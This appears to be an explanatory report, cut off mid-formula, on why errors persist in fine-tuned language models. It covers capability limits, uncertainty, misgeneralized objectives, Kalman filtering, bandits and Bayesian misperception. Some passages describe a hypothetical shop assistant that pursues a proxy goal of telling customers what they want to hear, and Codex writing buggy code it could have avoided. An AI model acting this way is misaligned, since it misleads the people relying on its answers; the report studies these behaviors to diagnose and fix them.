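# Persistent AI errors after fine-tuning: telling capability limits from unresolved uncertainty and misgeneralized objectives

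## What a persistent error is and three ways to explain it

A persistent error is a wrong output that an AI model still often produces after further training meant to remove it. For example, a developer might collect a language model's failures, train the model on corrections, test it again and find that many of the failures remain. The cause may lie in the network, in the evidence the training supplied, or in an objective the training instilled by accident. These causes need different remedies, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

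Language models acquire their behavior in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs a neural network over a very large amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the network better predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning is any further training after that. The simplest kind uses the same procedure on different text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT models, with up to 12 billion weights, on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-hosting site GitHub. GPT-3 had solved none of their test problems. The fine-tuned model, Codex, solved 28.8 percent with one attempt at each, and more training on correctly written functions raised that to 37.7 percent.

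In fine-tuning by reward, the model generates an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm makes answers that score better than expected more probable. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for questions with checkable answers, in which the algorithm takes a single right-or-wrong mark at the end and spreads it over the tokens as credit or blame. Unlike training on examples, which can show the model answers it would never have produced, fine-tuning by reward can act only on answers the model already produces now and then, so it cannot reinforce a right answer that never turns up.

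### What must be fixed first

Saying that an error persists is informative only if we specify the amount of training, the data and the test. An error that remains after five hundred corrections may disappear after five thousand, or after five hundred that cover different cases. The test must use new questions, because a model can memorize the corrected ones.

Whether a model fails a problem also depends on how the tester counts success. Codex solves 28.8 percent of the problems when it gets one attempt and 70.2 percent when it gets 100 attempts and only one has to succeed, so many problems count as failures under the first rule but not the second. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that any claim about what a model can do requires a set of queries and a condition for success. They count the sampling method and any hidden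 instructions in the prompt as background conditions of the test. A single failure is weak evidence under any rule. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that it may come from unstable generation, an ambiguous question or a fault in the program that extracts the answer, and therefore looks for stable patterns across groups of similar items.

### One wrong refund period, three explanations

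In an invented example, a shop used to refund any purchase within 60 days, then cut the period to 14 days for electronics only. Its customer-service assistant, a fine-tuned language model, still tells customers who want to return headphones that they have 60 days. The shop fine-tunes the model on a thousand conversations that its staff have checked, then asks it 200 new questions about electronics. The model still gives the old period in 120 of its answers.

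The error may come from a *capability limit*, meaning that the network cannot produce the right answer with the training available. The network may be too small to keep an exception separate from a rule that holds everywhere else. It may lack the knowledge that headphones count as electronics, or earlier training may have left its weights in a state that fine-tuning on a thousand conversations barely changes.

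Some capability limits exist only relative to the training that was tried, and a change in that training can often lift them. Suppose a shop's training data state the new policy in a sentence but include checked conversations only about laptops and phones. Two solutions fit these data equally well. The network could apply the 14 days to electronics in general, or it could recite the policy sentence but apply the 14 days only when the words "laptop" or "phone" appear. A human trainee who had read the policy would settle on the general rule, but a network may tend toward the narrow one. A network's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well is called its *inductive bias*. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes such bias as essential for learning from data. This network is capable of representing the general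 rule, and it might well learn it from conversations about forty kinds of gadget.

Or the evidence may not settle the answer, which is *unresolved uncertainty*. Suppose the staff checked the conversations against the shop's help pages, and seven in ten of those pages still give 60 days for electronics, with no dates to show which are current. If nothing else favors the newer pages, 60 days is the best guess. Even with a bigger network, a learner that always gives the most probable answer will then be wrong every time, and one that answers in proportion to the evidence will be wrong 70 percent of the time.

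The remaining explanation is a *misgeneralized objective*, a goal that the model pursues competently and that fits the training situations but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Suppose the reward was customers' ratings. While the 60-day rule covered everything, customers liked the accurate answer, so the unintended goal, or *proxy goal*, of "give the answer customers like" earned nearly the same reward as "state the policy". Training on the shop's thousand conversations may not change the proxy goal if they are all calm enquiries before a purchase, where a short refund period upsets nobody. The assistant then quotes 14 days to the shop's accountant and 60 to the customer who turns up on day 30 with broken headphones. To count against the proxy goal, the training needs *distinguishing examples*, cases in which the two goals call for different behavior. Researchers have deliberately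 produced misgeneralized objectives in small game-playing agents.

### When a model can but does not

In the appendix of the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues made an early attempt to make the difference between incapacity and a wrong objective measurable. They count a model as *capable* of a task if it has the capacity for it, even a latent one. Either of two signs is sufficient. The first is that a better prompt, direct surgery on the model, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used brings out the behavior without adding a new ability. The second is that the model is capable of another task that it could not do without being capable of the original one.

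A model is *intent misaligned* if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it is capable of both outputting A and distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. The paper presents these conditions as sufficient and acknowledges in a footnote that the definition has problems.

The Codex sense of "capable" is broad. The assistant that handles laptops correctly and headphones wrongly would probably count as capable, since a modest, better-chosen set of conversations would get it to answer correctly. Yet it has a capability limit under the training that the shop actually used. Finding that a model is capable in the Codex sense therefore doesn't rule out a fixable inductive bias as the cause of its error.

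The experiment used 158 programming problems, each with a written description and tests. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug that lets the code run but produces a wrong result, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character. Codex then received each problem either with no worked examples or after three, which were all correct or all subtly buggy. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

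Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues had expected something like this, because training to predict the next token rewards continuations that resemble the prompt, including its bugs. They concluded that Codex was misaligned. Its performance after correct examples showed that it could write better code. They assumed it could also tell when the user wanted better code, because they thought a little fine-tuning would easily teach it to detect the instruction, but they did not run that fine-tuning.

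They also raised an objection to their own reading. Buggy examples may be so unlike the training data that they disrupt the model's output, in which case it cannot write good code *after such a prompt*, and the result shows fragility. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, since GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common bugs. That is a fair response to the concern about unfamiliar examples, but it does not quite show that the model could have written correct code with the bugs still in the prompt.

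Later evidence is mixed. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the flaw inside the function that four models had to finish, and their success rates fell from between 41.1 and 54.9 percent to between 0.5 and 3.1 percent. Sometimes the models gave their usual completions, as if the flaw were absent. In other cases the output changed considerably but still failed, probably because good code rarely contains the kind of workaround needed. This second pattern is close to what the objection predicts. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. It had seven models complete code from real projects with a known history of bugs, and 44.44 percent of the bugs they introduced were identical to the historical one. A merely confused model seems unlikely to reproduce the exact old bug so often, though some bugs are natural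 mistakes to make.

The Codex study did not test whether training can restore good answers while the misleading material stays in the prompt. Nam and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B got 71.56 percent right on ARC, a reasoning benchmark. Ordinary reward training lowered that to 14.35 percent, while reward training on prompts that contained wrong suggestions raised it to 91.54 percent. The training set had 3,370 questions, far less data than pretraining uses, so by the Codex criterion the model already had the capacity. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU-Pro, a broader benchmark outside the training data, where accuracy went from 16.72 to 16.86 percent.

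Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, show a weaker form of the same effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed solutions into the prompts of 11 such models and typically found accuracy drops of 10 to 20 percent. Accuracy still fell substantially when the prompt labeled the draft as wrong. On ten hard competition problems, one failed draft lowered the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 51.88 to 17.50 percent, and fine-tuning the model to start afresh after spotting an error raised it only to 40.6 percent. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.75 to 88.13 percent. Chen and colleagues had expected the problem to persist and probably worsen with scale, but the GPT-5 result is evidence against that, at least for this kind of task.

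### Uncertainty that more data can and cannot remove

The refund example treated conflicting help pages as a single kind of problem, but learning theory divides it further. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the usual division by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can settle only the second question. Uncertainty from randomness in the process itself is *aleatoric*, or irreducible, while uncertainty from missing knowledge is *epistemic*, or reducible.

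They also divide a learner's error into three parts. Even the best conceivable predictor errs when the same input can have different outcomes, and this error is aleatoric. The best predictor a given type of model can express may be worse than that, and the one the learner finds from a finite dataset may be worse still. Both gaps count as epistemic, so epistemic uncertainty includes some of what this report calls a capability limit. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) follows the same usage, listing limited model capacity as a source of epistemic uncertainty and conflicting annotations as a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

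By that reasoning, the uncertainty created by the shop's contradictory pages is aleatoric. But if each page had a date, the contradiction would disappear. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out more generally that adding an informative feature to the input can make overlapping cases separable, so the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty holds only relative to a fixed setting.

"Reducible" also leaves open which data would do the reducing. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, starts from the standard formula, in which $D$ is the data, $Y$ the answer and $J$ a hidden fact that bears on it:

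$$H(Y \mid D) = H(Y \mid J, D) + I(J; Y \mid D)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer, averaged over possible datasets. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if one also knew the hidden fact. The second is the epistemic part, the amount by which knowing the hidden fact would reduce the uncertainty. Young then gives an example with two regions. All training data come from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, the label equals the hidden fact, which is itself a fair coin flip. Data from region 0 carry no information about the hidden fact, so the epistemic term for a question in region 1 stays at $\log 2$, or one bit, however large the dataset grows, but a single observation from region 1 would reduce it to zero.

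For the shop, region 0 is clothing and region 1 is electronics. If the conversations are all about shirts, the model can't learn the refund period for headphones from ten thousand more of them. In a noisy version of the example, when a share $\eta$ of the data comes from region 1, the amount of data needed grows as $1/\eta$. If only one conversation in ten thousand is about electronics, another thousand from the same mix will add almost no useful information. Persistent errors from unresolved uncertainty can therefore come from pure noise, too little data, or plenty of data from the wrong region.

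### When more than one explanation holds

More than one of the three explanations can apply to the same error, and fine-tuning can itself add a second cause to the first. For example, fine-tuning can make a model less able to recall a fact or resist a misleading user, which raises its measured misalignment without changing its underlying disposition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for broad misbehavior that appears after narrow fine-tuning, therefore flags any model whose capability score falls more than five percentage points below that of the model it came from. Models that lost more capability did tend to show larger shifts in behavior. But when the paper compared models with similar training and different training content, the size of the shift depended on the content, so lost capability did not fully explain the shifts.

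In the refund case, the help pages may disagree while the ratings also favor 60 days. Adding dates to the pages might then not change the answers, because the reward would still favor the old period. Distinguishing examples could also fail if the staff who grade them rely on outdated pages. So when a remedy fails on its own, that does not rule out the cause it was meant to address. The shop needs to find out which change, or pair of changes, would reduce the 120 wrong answers.

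## Errors a good learner keeps making when data are noisy or changing

Even if the shop dated its help pages, broadened its conversations and fixed its reward, some wrong answers could remain, because a learner can make the best possible use of its evidence and still be wrong. The lowest error rate it can reach depends on how noisy the evidence is and how fast the facts change. Both effects are easiest to calculate when the learner tracks a single number.

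Suppose the shop also sells second-hand headphones and wants to quote the going price every morning. The going price drifts a little overnight. One pair sells each day, for somewhat more or less than the going price, because buyers haggle. The shop sees each sale price but never the going price.

### The smallest error a tracker can reach

Let $x_t$ be the going price on day $t$, $y_t$ the sale price, and $m_{t-1}$ the shop's quote, based on sales through day $t-1$.

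$$x_t = x_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + n_t$$

The overnight drift $e_t$ has variance $q$, the *volatility*. The haggling noise $n_t$ has variance $r$, the *stochasticity*. Both are normally distributed around zero and independent from day to day. After each sale the shop moves its quote by a share $K$ of the prediction error, the gap between sale and quote:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + K\,(y_t - m_{t-1})$$

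That share is the *gain*. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) starts from the same model. For a learner that knows $q$ and $r$, the best rule is the Kalman filter, which computes the gain from the learner's uncertainty.

Call the variance of the shop's uncertainty about the going price $P$ just before a sale and $w$ just after it. The prediction error mixes the shop's own mistake, with variance $P$, and the haggling, with variance $r$, so its square averages $P + r$. The best correction is the share of that total which comes from the shop's own mistake:

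$$K = \frac{P}{P+r}$$

Making the correction leaves $w = (1-K)P$, and overnight drift then adds $q$. In the long run, the variance that each sale removes equals the variance that each night adds, so $KP = q$. Substituting for $K$ gives a quadratic equation, $P^2 - qP - qr = 0$, whose positive solution is

$$P = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qr}}{2}$$

With $q = 1$ and $r = 2$, in squared dollars, $P$ is $(1+3)/2 = 2$. The gain is $2/4 = 0.5$ and the squared prediction error averages $2 + 2 = 4$, a typical miss of two dollars. Haggling contributes 2 of that 4, last night's drift contributes 1, and the uncertainty left after yesterday's sale contributes 1. Another ten years of sales would not lower the total, because each night's drift adds as much uncertainty as the next sale removes. If the shop counted every quote more than a dollar off the sale price as an error, even the best possible learner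 would make an error on about 62 percent of days, however long it had been learning.

If $q = 0$, the going price never changes, so old sales stay as informative as new ones. Each sale adds $1/r$ to $1/P$, so $P$ shrinks toward zero. For a shop that starts with no information about the price, the gain on the $n$th sale is $1/n$, so its quote is the average of past sales. After 100 sales, $P$ is 0.02 and the squared error averages 2.02, nearly all of it due to haggling.

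When the price drifts, the shop's uncertainty about today's price could in principle be reduced, but the sales the shop can observe only keep it at a fixed level.

### What successive errors reveal about the gain

A learner may also use the wrong gain. Write $u_t = x_t - m_{t-1}$ for its own mistake before a sale. One update and one night later, the mistake is

$$u_{t+1} = (1-K)\,u_t - K n_t + e_{t+1}$$

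Setting the variance of both sides equal gives the long-run uncertainty for any fixed gain between 0 and 2:

$$P = \frac{q + K^2 r}{K(2-K)}$$

When $q = 1$ and $r = 2$, the minimum average squared prediction error is 4. A gain of 0.25 gives 4.57, only 14 percent above the minimum, and a gain of 0.75 gives 4.27, only 7 percent above it. An observer who doesn't know $q$ and $r$ can't know that the minimum is 4. If haggling had a variance of 2.43 instead of 2, a perfectly tuned learner would also average 4.57.

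The order of the errors is more informative. Today's prediction error is $u_t + n_t$, and tomorrow's is $u_{t+1} + n_{t+1}$. Tomorrow's drift and haggling are independent of anything today, so the covariance of the two errors is $(1-K)P - Kr$. Dividing by their variance, $P + r$, gives the correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{P}{P+r} - K$$

The fraction is the share of each prediction error that reflects a real mistake in the quote, and $K$ is the share the learner corrects. A learner that corrects too little leaves part of its mistake in place, so a quote that was too low today tends to be too low tomorrow. A learner that corrects too much overshoots, so its errors tend to alternate in sign. The correlation between successive errors is zero only at the best gain.

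| World | Gain | Mean squared prediction error | Correlation of successive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting ($q=1$, $r=2$) | 0.25 | 4.57 | +0.31 |
| Drifting ($q=1$, $r=2$) | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Drifting ($q=1$, $r=2$) | 0.75 | 4.27 | −0.22 |
| Constant ($q=0$, $r=2$) | 0.50 | 2.67 | −0.25 |

Errors further apart are also correlated, but the correlation is multiplied by $1-K$ for each extra day between them. For the sluggish learner, the correlations at one, two and three days are 0.31, 0.23 and 0.18, a pattern that is easy to spot. For the jumpy learner, the correlation almost vanishes after two days. With a hundred days of sales, we could estimate the correlation to within about 0.1, enough to see +0.31 clearly and −0.22 fairly clearly. But we could estimate the mean squared error only to within about 0.6, so 4.57 would be hard to distinguish from 4.

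Engineers have relied on this property for decades. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) credits Kailath with the general result that any gain other than the best one leaves correlated errors. It credits Mehra with the first widely used method for tuning a filter based on that result, in the early 1970s. *A Kalman Filter Approach for Biomolecular Systems with Noise Covariance Updating* (2017) tests a filter by counting how many of its error correlations fall outside the range expected by chance. In all three of the paper's examples, a filter that kept revising its estimate of the volatility came closer to passing this test than filters with a fixed estimate.

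A badly tuned learner's errors can even be used to find the right tuning. *Data-driven Estimation, Tracking, and System Identification* (2023), which tracks a moving spot of light, deliberately starts with a poor gain, measures the resulting correlations, solves for both noise variances and computes the proper gain from them. The headphone example shows why this works. Suppose an observer knows that the gain is 0.25 and measures a variance of 4.57 and a correlation of 0.31. Adding the correlation to the gain gives $P/(P+r) = 0.56$, so $P = 2.57$ and $r = 2$. The formula for $P$ then gives $q = 1$.

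A correlation of zero does not show that a filter's noise estimates are right, because the best gain depends only on the ratio $q/r$. The best gain is also 0.5 when $q = 10$ and $r = 20$, though the squared error is then 40. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* points out that a filter can have the right gain even when both its noise estimates are far off. Correlated errors are also ambiguous, because they may come from a wrong model of how the hidden value moves rather than a wrong gain. If the going price rose steadily by a dollar a night, the shop's quotes would lag behind it even at a gain that suits random drift. The section "What the pattern of errors reveals" covers further problems with applying the test to language models.

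### Believing in change that isn't there, and missing change that is

In the last row of the table, the going price is constant, but the learner wrongly assumes that it changes ($q = 1$) and so keeps its gain at 0.5. Each sale moves its quote halfway toward the price that buyer paid. Its quotes scatter around the true price with a standard deviation of about 82 cents, as widely on day 10,000 as on day 20, and its squared error stays at 2.67 when it could approach 2. The fault lies in a false assumption about the world, since the same gain is exactly right when the price really drifts. An outside observer might well blame the learner's capacity instead, because its quotes never settle despite ample evidence. A learner that can remember only recent sales behaves similarly without holding any such assumption.

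The opposite mistake leads to larger errors. If a shop assumes the price is constant and averages all its past sales while the price drifts with $q = 1$, its expected squared error is about 12.6 after 30 sales and more than 100 after 300, so its quotes get worse as it collects more data.

Letting a price wander without limit exaggerates the damage, but a similar result holds when the hidden facts can only switch between "low" and "high". *Social Learning in non-stationary environments* (Boursier, Perchet and Scarsini, 2020) models customers who read earlier buyers' reviews before deciding whether to buy. The product has several features, each good or bad, and its quality changes in any round with probability at most $\eta$. The paper measures the total value that these customers lose over $T$ rounds compared with customers who always know the current quality.

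Customers who know that quality can change lose an amount of order $\ln(2/\eta)\,\eta T$. Even someone who learned the true quality one round late would lose on the order of $\eta T$, since nobody can foresee a change, so having to infer quality from noisy reviews multiplies the loss by only a logarithmic factor. Customers who apply Bayes' rule correctly but assume that quality is fixed can lose an amount of order $T$. That is a constant loss per round, however rare the changes are, as long as the period is long enough to contain some. With $\eta = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the loss is roughly 530 for customers who know quality can change and 10,000 for those who assume it is fixed. The second figure is a worst case that holds for some payoffs and patterns of change, but not necessarily all.

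The reason is the confidence that builds up during stable periods. If a thousand reviews have pointed to good quality and the product then deteriorates, an unaware customer needs about a thousand contrary reviews to change their mind, assuming good and bad reviews carry equal weight. An aware customer always assigns a probability of around $\eta$ to quality having just changed. This caps their confidence, so a number of contrary reviews proportional to $\ln(1/\eta)$ is enough to change their mind. Boursier and colleagues note that a similar bound holds for customers who know only an upper limit on the rate of change.

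### Why learners confuse noise with change

Most learners have to estimate volatility and stochasticity from the same observations they learn from. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning*, explain that this is hard because an increase in either makes outcomes more surprising, but a learner should respond to volatility by learning faster and to stochasticity by learning slower.

Their simulations combine each of two levels of volatility, 0.5 and 1.5, with each of two levels of stochasticity, 1 and 3. By the formulas above, a learner that knew both values would use a gain of 0.50 when both are low. Raising only the volatility increases the squared prediction error from 2.0 to 3.2 and the best gain to 0.69. Raising only the stochasticity increases the squared error to 4.5 but lowers the best gain to 0.33. A learner that looks only at the size of its errors therefore can't tell whether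 to raise or lower its gain.

A learner can tell volatility from stochasticity by how similar consecutive outcomes are. When the hidden value moves, it stays near its new level for a while, so volatility makes consecutive outcomes more alike. Haggling doesn't carry over to the next day, so stochasticity makes them less alike. Piray and Daw built a learner that uses this difference to estimate both quantities at once. In their simulations, it recovered the four combinations and adjusted its learning speed in the right directions.

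They then disabled the estimates of stochasticity and volatility one at a time. The learner that could not detect changes in stochasticity attributed the extra noise to volatility and learned faster, rather than ignoring the noise. The learner that could not detect changes in volatility attributed the hidden value's larger movements to noise and learned more slowly.

A simplified calculation shows how large this reversal can be. Suppose a learner always assumes a stochasticity of 1 and adjusts its volatility estimate to account for the size of its errors. If the true stochasticity rises from 1 to 3 while volatility stays at 0.5, the learner's gain rises from 0.50 to about 0.82, although it should fall to 0.33. The higher gain also makes its errors larger, which it treats as further evidence of change. A learner that always assumes a volatility of 0.5 and attributes the rest of its error to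 stochasticity makes the opposite mistake. If the true volatility rises to 1.5, its gain falls to about 0.37, although it should rise to 0.69.

Animals and people show signs of both confusions. In experiments that Piray and Daw reanalyzed, a sudden change in what a light and tone predicted made healthy rats learn faster afterwards but rats with damage to part of the amygdala learn more slowly. A learner that cannot detect volatility reproduces that reversal. A learner that cannot detect stochasticity reproduces a finding that people with high social anxiety did worse than others when a task was stable and about as well when it was volatile.

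The anxiety account is less secure than the rat result. It predicts that anxious people learn faster in general, but one study found no significant effect, though larger ones did. Ordinary learners also confuse noise with volatility. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, volatility and noise varied independently, and participants correctly learned faster when volatility rose, but they also learned faster when only noise rose. The study attributes this to people responding sensibly to a coarse estimate of noise. People probably differ considerably, since *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* cites earlier evidence that humans do distinguish volatility from noise, to varying degrees.

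The reversal helps tell explanations apart because an experimenter can provoke it. If only the noise increases, an intact learner should learn more slowly, and one that learns faster has probably mistaken noise for change. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* reports a human experiment of this kind, in which participants move a bucket to catch coins dropped by an invisible bird, under all four combinations of high and low volatility and stochasticity.

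### How much change a learner can keep up with

The shop sees a sale every day whatever price it quotes, but many learners see only the results of the actions they choose, so they also have to decide when to gather information. The standard model is the *bandit problem*, in which the learner picks one of several actions each round and sees the reward for that action only. Its *regret* is the reward it loses compared with always picking the action that is best at the time.

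When the rewards change, the best action changes with them, and Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, bound the regret by how unpredictable those changes are. Their measure is the *entropy rate* $H$ of the sequence of best actions. For sequences with a stable statistical pattern, this is the uncertainty that remains about the next best action for someone who knows all the previous ones. Their bound applies to Thompson sampling, a widely used method that picks each action with the probability that it is currently the best one. With $k$ actions and rewards whose spread is at most $\sigma$, its long-run regret per round is at most

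$$\sigma\sqrt{2kH}$$

The proof bounds regret in terms of the information the learner gains. The learner cannot gain more information about the sequence of best actions than the sequence contains, and Thompson sampling limits the squared regret per unit of information gained.

Only changes in which action is *best* count toward $H$. In one of their examples, two versions of a website share large, fast swings in performance, and each also has slower swings of its own. Over 1,000 rounds, performance moves constantly but the better version changes only five times. In simulation, the regret of several algorithms depended on the slow individual swings and hardly at all on the fast shared ones. With this example's values, the formula limits Thompson sampling's regret to about $0.39\sigma$ per round. Similarly, the shop could probably reword its help pages every week without making the refund assistant's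 task harder, provided the correct refund period rarely changes.

For $k$ actions and an average time $\tau \geq k$ between changes of the best action, Min and Russo construct a problem in which every algorithm has a regret per round of at least a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{k/\tau}$. This lower bound halves if the best action lasts four times as long on average. Other problems with the same $k$ and $\tau$ may be easier, so the bound alone does not show that a particular learner's errors are unavoidable.

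A learner wastes effort if it chases a best action that changes too fast to follow. It may do better by aiming for a good action that changes less often, for example by switching only when its current choice falls behind the best one by more than a set margin. Min and Russo prove that a modified version of Thompson sampling can compete with such a target however erratic the environment is. A tester who compares this learner with the best action in every round would record many errors, even though trying to correct them all could lower the learner's reward.

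### How a correct model can stay wrong

All the errors so far come from noise, change or a false belief about them. In the model, customers who read reviews can keep learning because some people buy the product whatever its reputation, so new reviews keep arriving. Without those buyers, learning can fail even if quality never changes.

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove a stronger result. Their learner has the correct model of an unchanging world and updates by Bayes' rule, but it generally ends up with a wrong belief because its own choices stop producing informative data.

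In their main example, a firm sets an advertising level $x$ and sees sales of

$$y = \alpha + \beta x + \varepsilon$$

The firm doesn't know the baseline $\alpha$ or the return on advertising $\beta$. The noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. Advertising at level $x$ costs $x^2/2$, so the most profitable level is $x = \beta$. A firm that maximizes each period's expected profit therefore sets $x$ to its current estimate of $\beta$.

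Suppose the true baseline and return are both 10, but the firm believes the baseline is 26 and the return is 8. It advertises at level 8 and expects sales of $26 + 8 \times 8 = 90$. Actual sales average $10 + 10 \times 8$, which is also 90. Because its prediction is correct on average, the firm has no reason to revise its belief, though advertising at level 10 would raise its average profit from 58 to 60. A belief that correctly predicts the results of the action it leads to is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. This example has a curve of such equilibria.

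The existence of these beliefs doesn't show that a learner will get stuck at one. Noise keeps shifting the firm's estimate slightly, and its advertising shifts as a result. Observations at two different advertising levels are enough to identify both unknowns, so one might expect these small shifts to reveal the truth eventually.

The proof shows that they die out too quickly. What the firm knows about the return grows with the *square* of the gap $D$ between its current advertising level and its past average. A small gap produces little information, which changes the estimate only slightly and so keeps the next gap small. Approximately,

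$$D_{t+1} \approx \left(1 + \frac{c}{V_t}\,\varepsilon_{t+1}\right) D_t$$

where $V_t$ is the precision of the estimated return and $c$ measures how strongly advertising responds to that estimate. The factor in brackets averages 1, but repeated multiplication by such a factor shrinks a number. If the factor is 1.5 one time and 0.5 the next, the gap ends up at 75 percent of its original size. This pull toward zero weakens as $V_t$ grows, and most of the work in the proof goes into showing that it remains strong enough to keep $V_t$ finite. Learning the true return would require $V_t$ to grow without limit.

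The result covers any decision rule that meets two conditions. The action must depend smoothly on the learner's beliefs when the learner is nearly certain. The action must also change when the learner revises its estimate of the slope without changing the outcome it predicts for the current action. For almost every true parameter value for which both conditions hold, the estimated slope converges to a wrong number with probability one. Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers whose initial best guess was exactly right. After 5,000 periods, 56 percent overestimated their baseline and 44 percent underestimated it, and the two groups differed only in the luck of their early sales.

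A rule that steers the predicted outcome toward a fixed target, as a thermostat does, violates the second condition, and in one such case the learner finds the truth with probability close to one if it starts nearby. But an error can also persist when the learner's actions don't respond to its beliefs at all. A firm stuck at a spending cap can keep a wrong estimate indefinitely because all its data come from one advertising level.

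*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that a firm can stay wrong even when it values what each action will teach it. Outside some exceptional cases, a firm following the most profitable strategy has no chance of learning the full truth. This holds for every discount factor below one, meaning for any firm that values future profit even slightly less than present profit. When the firm is nearly certain, an experiment costs little but is also worth little, so the firm varies its actions too little to learn the truth. In simulations with a true return of 1, firms that started out believing 0.5 ended at a median of 0.53, and firms that started at 1.5 ended at 1.36.

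A learner can learn fully and still earn the best achievable payoff only if it has unlimited patience. This result is consistent with the good reputation of methods such as Thompson sampling, because bandit research usually judges a method by its long-run performance, which ignores when the losses from experimenting occur. That timing matters to a firm that discounts the future.

The correlation test would not catch this kind of error, because once the firm has settled, its prediction errors are almost entirely noise and are uncorrelated, like those of a firm that knows the truth. A trial at a different advertising level would expose the error. At level 4, the firm that believes in a baseline of 26 and a return of 8 expects sales of 58, while the true average is 50, a gap eight times the standard deviation of the noise. Kaji and colleagues accept that mandated experiments, outside data or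 natural variation could change their conclusion. Their model is also narrow, since it assumes a straight-line relationship, normally distributed noise and a world that never changes.

The first paper applies its result to AI agents that repeatedly set bids or prices to maximize a per-period objective. Neither paper studies language models, so applying their results to fine-tuning by reward is an inference. The situations are similar because such training can reinforce only answers the model already gives. For example, a refund assistant that almost always says "60 days" gets hardly any ratings on answers that give the 14-day rule.

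But the usual algorithms do not update beliefs by Bayes' rule, and they choose among separate pieces of text instead of moving along a continuous scale. They also sample answers at random, which forces some experimentation. The theorems therefore do not establish that fine-tuning by reward gets stuck in this way. If it does, the remedy should resemble the trial at level 4. The shop would have to add the missing answers to the training, and more rounds of rating the assistant's usual answers would help very little.

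## How limited memory can pass for a changing world

A learner that wrongly believes the price of headphones keeps changing never settles on a quote, and an observer might blame its memory. The observer could just as easily make the opposite mistake with a learner that has too little memory for an unchanging world. Such a learner often does best to keep revising what it knows, so it behaves as if it were tracking real change.

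Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a program that predicts electricity prices in a place with only two seasons, summer and winter, each with its own fixed price pattern. A large neural network that knows the season eventually learns both patterns and has nothing left to learn. A small network with room for only one pattern does better if it relearns the current season's pattern each time the season changes. People do the same when they relearn how to fill in an unchanged tax form every year.

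### One slot for two prices

Suppose second-hand headphones always sell for around $40 in summer and $60 in winter, each season lasts 100 days, and haggling again adds a variance of 2. A shop that can store two prices and read a calendar ends up with a mean squared error of 2, all of it from haggling.

If a shop can store only one number and uses it to average all past sales, it quotes about $50 all year and its squared error averages 102. If it uses a fixed gain instead, it does badly for a few days after each change of season and well the rest of the time. A jump of $20 every 100 days adds as much to its mean squared error as a random overnight drift with a variance of 4, because $20^2/100 = 4$. The formulas for a drifting price then give a best gain of 0.73 and an average squared error of 7.46.

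Errors on successive days are uncorrelated at that gain, as they are for a well-tuned learner tracking a price that really drifts. So neither the average size of the errors nor their day-to-day correlation shows that the shop has too little memory. The two cases differ only when errors are compared over a longer span. This shop makes its big errors at the start of each season, when its estimates are too low in one season and too high in the next, so its errors 100 days apart have a correlation of −0.58. With random drift, that correlation would be close to zero.

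The advantage of adapting depends on the order of the data. If summer and winter sales arrived in random order, yesterday's sale would predict today's price no better than a sale from last year, and the one-number shop's best option would be to settle on $50. Developers usually shuffle the examples they use for fine-tuning, which removes most of the benefit. The effect should matter more when developers update a model on data in the order it arrives.

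### The big world hypothesis

The *big world hypothesis* extends the two-season example to learning in general. It holds that the world is bigger than any agent in it, so an agent may lack the capacity for the best fixed solution and should keep updating an approximate one. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Javed and Sutton.

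On this view, whether a world counts as changing depends partly on who is learning about it. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, make that precise. Let $X_t$ be the observation at time $t$ and $U_t$ what the agent's memory then holds. They call an environment nonstationary with respect to an agent if

$$I(X_{t+1};\, X_{t+2:\infty} \mid U_t)$$

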